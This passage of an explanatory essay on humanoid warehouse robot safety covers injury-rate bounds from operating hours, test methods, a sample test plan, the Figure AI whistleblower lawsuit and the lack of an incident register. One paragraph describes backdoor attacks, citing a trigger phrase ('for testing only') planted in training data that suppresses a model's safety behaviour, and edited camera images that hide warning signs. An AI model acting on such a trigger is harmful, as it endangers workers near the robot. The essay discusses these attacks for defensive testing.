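For Digit, the bound is 3/65,000, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour, which is one injury in about 21,700 hours. Crowe reports that Agility plans to deploy around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027. If each worked 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would run for 3.2 million hours a year and, at the upper bound, cause nearly 150 injuries. The true number could be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to rule this out.

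To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, Agility would need about 3 million hours without an injury, 46 times as many as it has reported. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The 800 robots would take about eleven months to reach 3 million hours, and the 7,000 that Agility plans to have by 2030 would take less than six weeks.

But if the true rate were 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the robots would injure about 140 people in those 3 million hours. A safety case therefore has to justify putting the robots to work before they start, though operating hours can confirm it afterwards.

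Operating hours are much better at exposing common faults. A defect that makes a robot fall once every 1,000 hours would have shown up about 65 times by now, and engineers would presumably have fixed it. Engineers can also use the hours to measure how fast joints wear and how often communication fails.

### Injuries and failed safety functions

The target of 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour is the same number as the upper limit for PL d, but the PL d limit applies to dangerous failures of a safety function. Such a failure injures somebody only if a person is in the way before a technician finds the fault.

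Suppose a safety function fails dangerously once in a million hours and a technician tests it once a day. If the robot works behind a barrier, somebody might come within its reach on one day in 100. In a picking aisle where the robot meets six people an hour, somebody comes within reach every day, so the same failure rate could lead to about 100 times as many injuries.

Injuries can also happen when no safety function has failed, as with the swollen battery in the charging bay or a robot that falls because somebody bumped into it, so meeting PL d doesn't guarantee a low injury rate. Nor is a low injury rate evidence that the robot meets PL d. Engineers calculate the performance level, as they do for the bolted arm, because running a robot for millions of hours first would be impractical.

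### Why Digit's hours transfer poorly

Earlier Digit models worked behind barriers, so their hours are mostly evidence that barriers keep people away from robots. For a robot that shares an aisle with people, the relevant hours are those with a person within reach. If these were 1% of Digit's total, or 650 hours, the upper bound on the injury rate would rise to one injury in about 217 hours of exposure. Agility hasn't published the actual share.

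Digit 5 also has redesigned legs and carries about 23 kg, up from 16 kg, so the older models' record of staying upright may not apply to it. Digit 4 was known for stacking plastic bins, and Agility designed Digit 5 to load equipment, sort parts and inspect items as well.

The software keeps changing too. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes how the company adds skills by combining conventional control with human demonstrations, reinforcement learning and simulation. If the 65,000 hours were split equally among five substantially different versions, the latest would have only 13,000 hours of operation and an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Agility says on an NVIDIA customer page that it expects Digit to adapt to new workflows and layouts in hours instead of weeks. Evidence from the old layout would then go out of date just as fast.

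The sites also differ. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* describes Digit as working in manufacturing, distribution and logistics. If nine sites shared the hours equally, each would have about 7,200, and a tenth site would start with none. A hazard that exists at only one of the nine, such as a polished ramp, would therefore have had far less time to cause an accident than the total operating hours.

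Some of an older robot's record carries over to a new model. If Digit 5 uses the same battery or radio as Digit 4, Digit 4's operating hours are good evidence about that part. A sensible rule is to count, for each claim in the safety case, only the hours in which the relevant parts and conditions were the same.

Other published figures measure productivity. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports more than 300,000 orders moved and availability of 98% to 100%. At 98%, a robot is unavailable for 20 hours in every 1,000, and the figure doesn't distinguish downtime caused by a flat battery from downtime caused by a fall.

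### What other evidence can support

Most claims in a safety case need evidence that engineers can produce before the robot meets the public or a full shift of workers.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection on the safety channel | The channel responds correctly to every fault on a list | Faults missing from the list, and how often any fault occurs |
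| Measured stopping and fall tests | Stopping distance, fall reach and success rate in the tested conditions | Other floors, loads and shoves |
| Simulation | Which of many situations most need a physical test | Anything the simulator models wrongly |
| Scenario tests of the model | How one version handles known hazards compared with another | Unfamiliar hazards, and how often hazards arise on site |
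| Adversarial testing | A particular attack works | Whether some other attack would work |
| Staged trials with people | How people behave near the robot, and how often they approach it | Rare injuries |
| Near-miss reports | Trends, and whether the case's assumptions still hold | Events that nobody noticed or reported |

Fault injection is efficient because engineers can cause a fault 50 times in an afternoon, even if it would occur naturally only once a century. Kolhar considers hardware-in-the-loop testing effective for robots with simple or fixed behaviour. These tests connect the real controller to a simulated body, so engineers can cut off a sensor mid-step without dropping a 66 kg robot. The method suits the safety channel, whose software doesn't learn in service, better than the foundation model, which can fail without any fault to inject.

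The rule of three also applies to trials. If the humanoid sits down 3,000 times without falling, the 95% upper bound on its fall rate is one in 1,000 attempts under those conditions. Matching PL d in the rough comparison earlier would require fewer than one fall in six million stops, which would take about 18 million tests without a fall to show. At two minutes per test, one robot would need 68 years. Nobody can show by testing that falls are rare enough, so the safety case has to keep people out of reach of a fall.

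A simulator can run 18 million stops, but extra runs reduce only random error. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, more runs will make the result more precise but still wrong. Kolhar recommends validating learned behaviour with the techniques developers use in training, such as randomising the conditions and generating hostile environments. This saves effort, but a robot that learned to balance by exploiting an error in the simulator will also pass tests in that simulator. Engineers should first check that the simulator reproduces a set of measured stops that its developers haven't seen.

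Scenario tests cover semantic hazards but have the same weaknesses as the planning benchmarks. A reviewer needs to read each failure, because the failure rate doesn't show severity. A model that fails one scene in 100 might have declined to pick up a tote with a crooked label, or it might have carried a smoking tote past six people.

Unlike the other methods, adversarial testing can't use the rule of three. Sinha and colleagues describe how a trigger hidden in a model's training data can make an innocuous phrase such as "for testing only" suppress the model's safety behaviour. Three thousand ordinary requests would probably never include the phrase, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. The paper also mentions attackers who edit warning signs out of the robot's camera images. A successful attack proves that there is a weakness, but if the testers' attacks fail, the next attacker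 may still succeed. Testers can reach firmer conclusions about the safety channel, because it has a limited number of inputs and they can try to get a forbidden command through each one.

Trials with people can endanger them. Sinha and colleagues raise this problem for training data, because a robot needs examples of dangerous situations to learn about them, and it applies equally to tests. A careful team would start with dummies for anything that could end in contact, then use trained staff with remote stop buttons, and only then test during ordinary shifts. The team could also use these trials to find out whether people can predict the robot's movements. An observer could pause the robot mid-task and ask a picker which way it is about to turn.

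Near misses are useful because they are much more common than injuries. The warehouse could define one as any moment when a person is inside the protective field and the robot is still walking after it should have stopped. Software can find these moments in the logs. A drop from 40 a month to 20 after the warehouse moves a rack would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, whereas a change in the injury rate might take decades to detect. But nobody knows how many near misses there are for each injury with a humanoid, so engineers can't convert one rate into the other.

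### A test plan for the warehouse robot

The numbers below are illustrative and based on the robot's limits from earlier sections: a top speed of 1.2 m/s, a maximum load of 15 kg, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and 1.5 seconds to reach a stable posture.

| Test | How much | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Send forbidden commands from the model's computer | 10,000, covering every connection to the safety channel | None reaches a motor |
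| Inject faults, including a voltage drop in mid-step | Every listed fault 20 times | The robot begins to stop within 0.3 seconds every time |
| Stop from full speed with the heaviest tote and a low battery | 300 stops, at random points in the step | The robot never travels more than 1.26 m or takes more than 1.8 seconds |
| Stop and sit down, with a slack safety line overhead | 3,000 times, on every type of floor on the site | No falls, and a catch by the line counts as a fall |
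| Cut all power while the robot walks | 30 falls, in every direction | Nothing lands more than 2.23 m from where the robot stood |
| Approach the robot upright, crouching, half hidden and carrying boxes | 3,000 approaches, mostly with dummies | The robot detects every one by 6.7 m |
| Give the model unusual scenes from this site | 500, including a smoking tote | No unlisted task starts, and no severe failure that the approved version avoided |
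| Let outside testers attack the system | Two people for ten days | No unlisted task starts, and no command bypasses the safety channel |
| Run a staged trial | 200 hours in closed aisles, 200 with trained staff, 500 on ordinary shifts | No contact, and no more encounters an hour than the case assumes |

The reason for measuring 300 stops is that the longest of 299 random stops has a 95% chance of exceeding at least 99% of all the stops the robot would make in those conditions, whatever the distribution of stopping distances. Up to one stop in 100 might still be longer, so the protective field needs some margin beyond the longest stop measured.

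Even if the robot passes the plan, the 3,000 sitting tests can't rule out a fall rate of almost one in 1,000, which is far too high for a robot that makes six protective stops an hour. The plan also can't rule out too high a rate of missed detections. The safety case therefore still depends on reserving each aisle for either people or the robot, and on a protective field that covers the area the robot could hit if it fell. The 900 hours of trials are far too few to establish a low injury rate. They are meant to check the case's assumptions, such as six encounters an hour.

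A team that fails the sitting test may be tempted to run it again. A robot that falls once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 5% chance of passing by luck in one run of the test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The team should restart the test only after finding and fixing the cause of the failure, and the safety case should list every run.

Engineers must also decide which faults to put on the list. Many rank them by a risk priority number, which multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Kolhar points out that a catastrophic failure scored 10, 1 and 1 gets the same number as a far milder one scored 1, 1 and 10. In the warehouse, the robot falling onto a picker could get the same rank as a status light that fails unnoticed. Engineers would do better to test every fault that could kill somebody, however unlikely it seems, and use the ranking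 for the rest.

### Accidents and the Figure lawsuit

The first person known to have been killed by a robot, Robert Williams, died in January 1979 in a storage system at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. By one account, the system had given wrong stock readings, so Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck him. Normal running with nobody in the racks, for however many hours, would have been poor evidence of what would happen when someone climbed in. A humanoid's safety case has to cover similar situations, such as a picker entering a reserved aisle because the robot has stopped delivering.

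Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that it dismissed several of his concerns and proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He also says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*, 2025).

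According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Gruendel also alleges that he supplied a detailed safety plan before a funding round and that executives then "gutted" it. He says Figure fired him days after he raised his concerns with senior leaders. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court, according to Notebookcheck. The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, a summary of a CNBC article.

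A verdict might not settle whether the robots are safe, because the suit is about why Figure dismissed an employee. A jury could decide that without estimating how often a robot would hurt anyone. The claim about skulls describes a hazard, and any humanoid strong enough to lift heavy boxes is likely to have a similar one. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how fast the robot moves near people, how close they come to it and how reliably it stops, all of which an assessor could measure.

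### What nobody counts

Humanoid makers and their customers have no common register of incidents, and existing databases are a poor substitute. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that distinguishes hazards from incidents. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) classifies the Figure suit as an incident, although no harm had occurred, according to its AI-generated explanation. A count based on the monitor would therefore include this lawsuit but could easily miss a worker's injury, such as a bruised shoulder, that was never reported in the news.

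Without a register, outsiders don't have the injury counts and operating hours they need to calculate an injury rate. Agility has published its operating hours but not an injury count, and the Figure lawsuit contains allegations but doesn't give operating hours. Falls that hit nobody are probably the best early warning, but they are even harder to find out about. Kolhar notes that anyone can now buy a humanoid for $14,000 without a reviewed safety certification. Nobody is compiling records of what happens to those robots either.

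Manufacturers lose information too if they don't pool their records. Suppose ten of them each have 65,000 operating hours and use a similar knee joint, which fails and injures somebody on average once in 100,000 hours. About half of the manufacturers would have seen no injury and might think their design was sound. Most of the others would have seen one and might put it down to bad luck. Their combined records would show six or seven injuries, enough for them to recognise a pattern and replace the joint.

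A useful register would record hours, encounters with people, falls, contacts and near misses, along with the software version and whether the robot worked behind a barrier. If reporting were voluntary, the companies that reported honestly would look the most dangerous. The EU's planned rules for AI in machinery are due to include reporting of serious incidents, but a fall in an empty aisle may not count as one.
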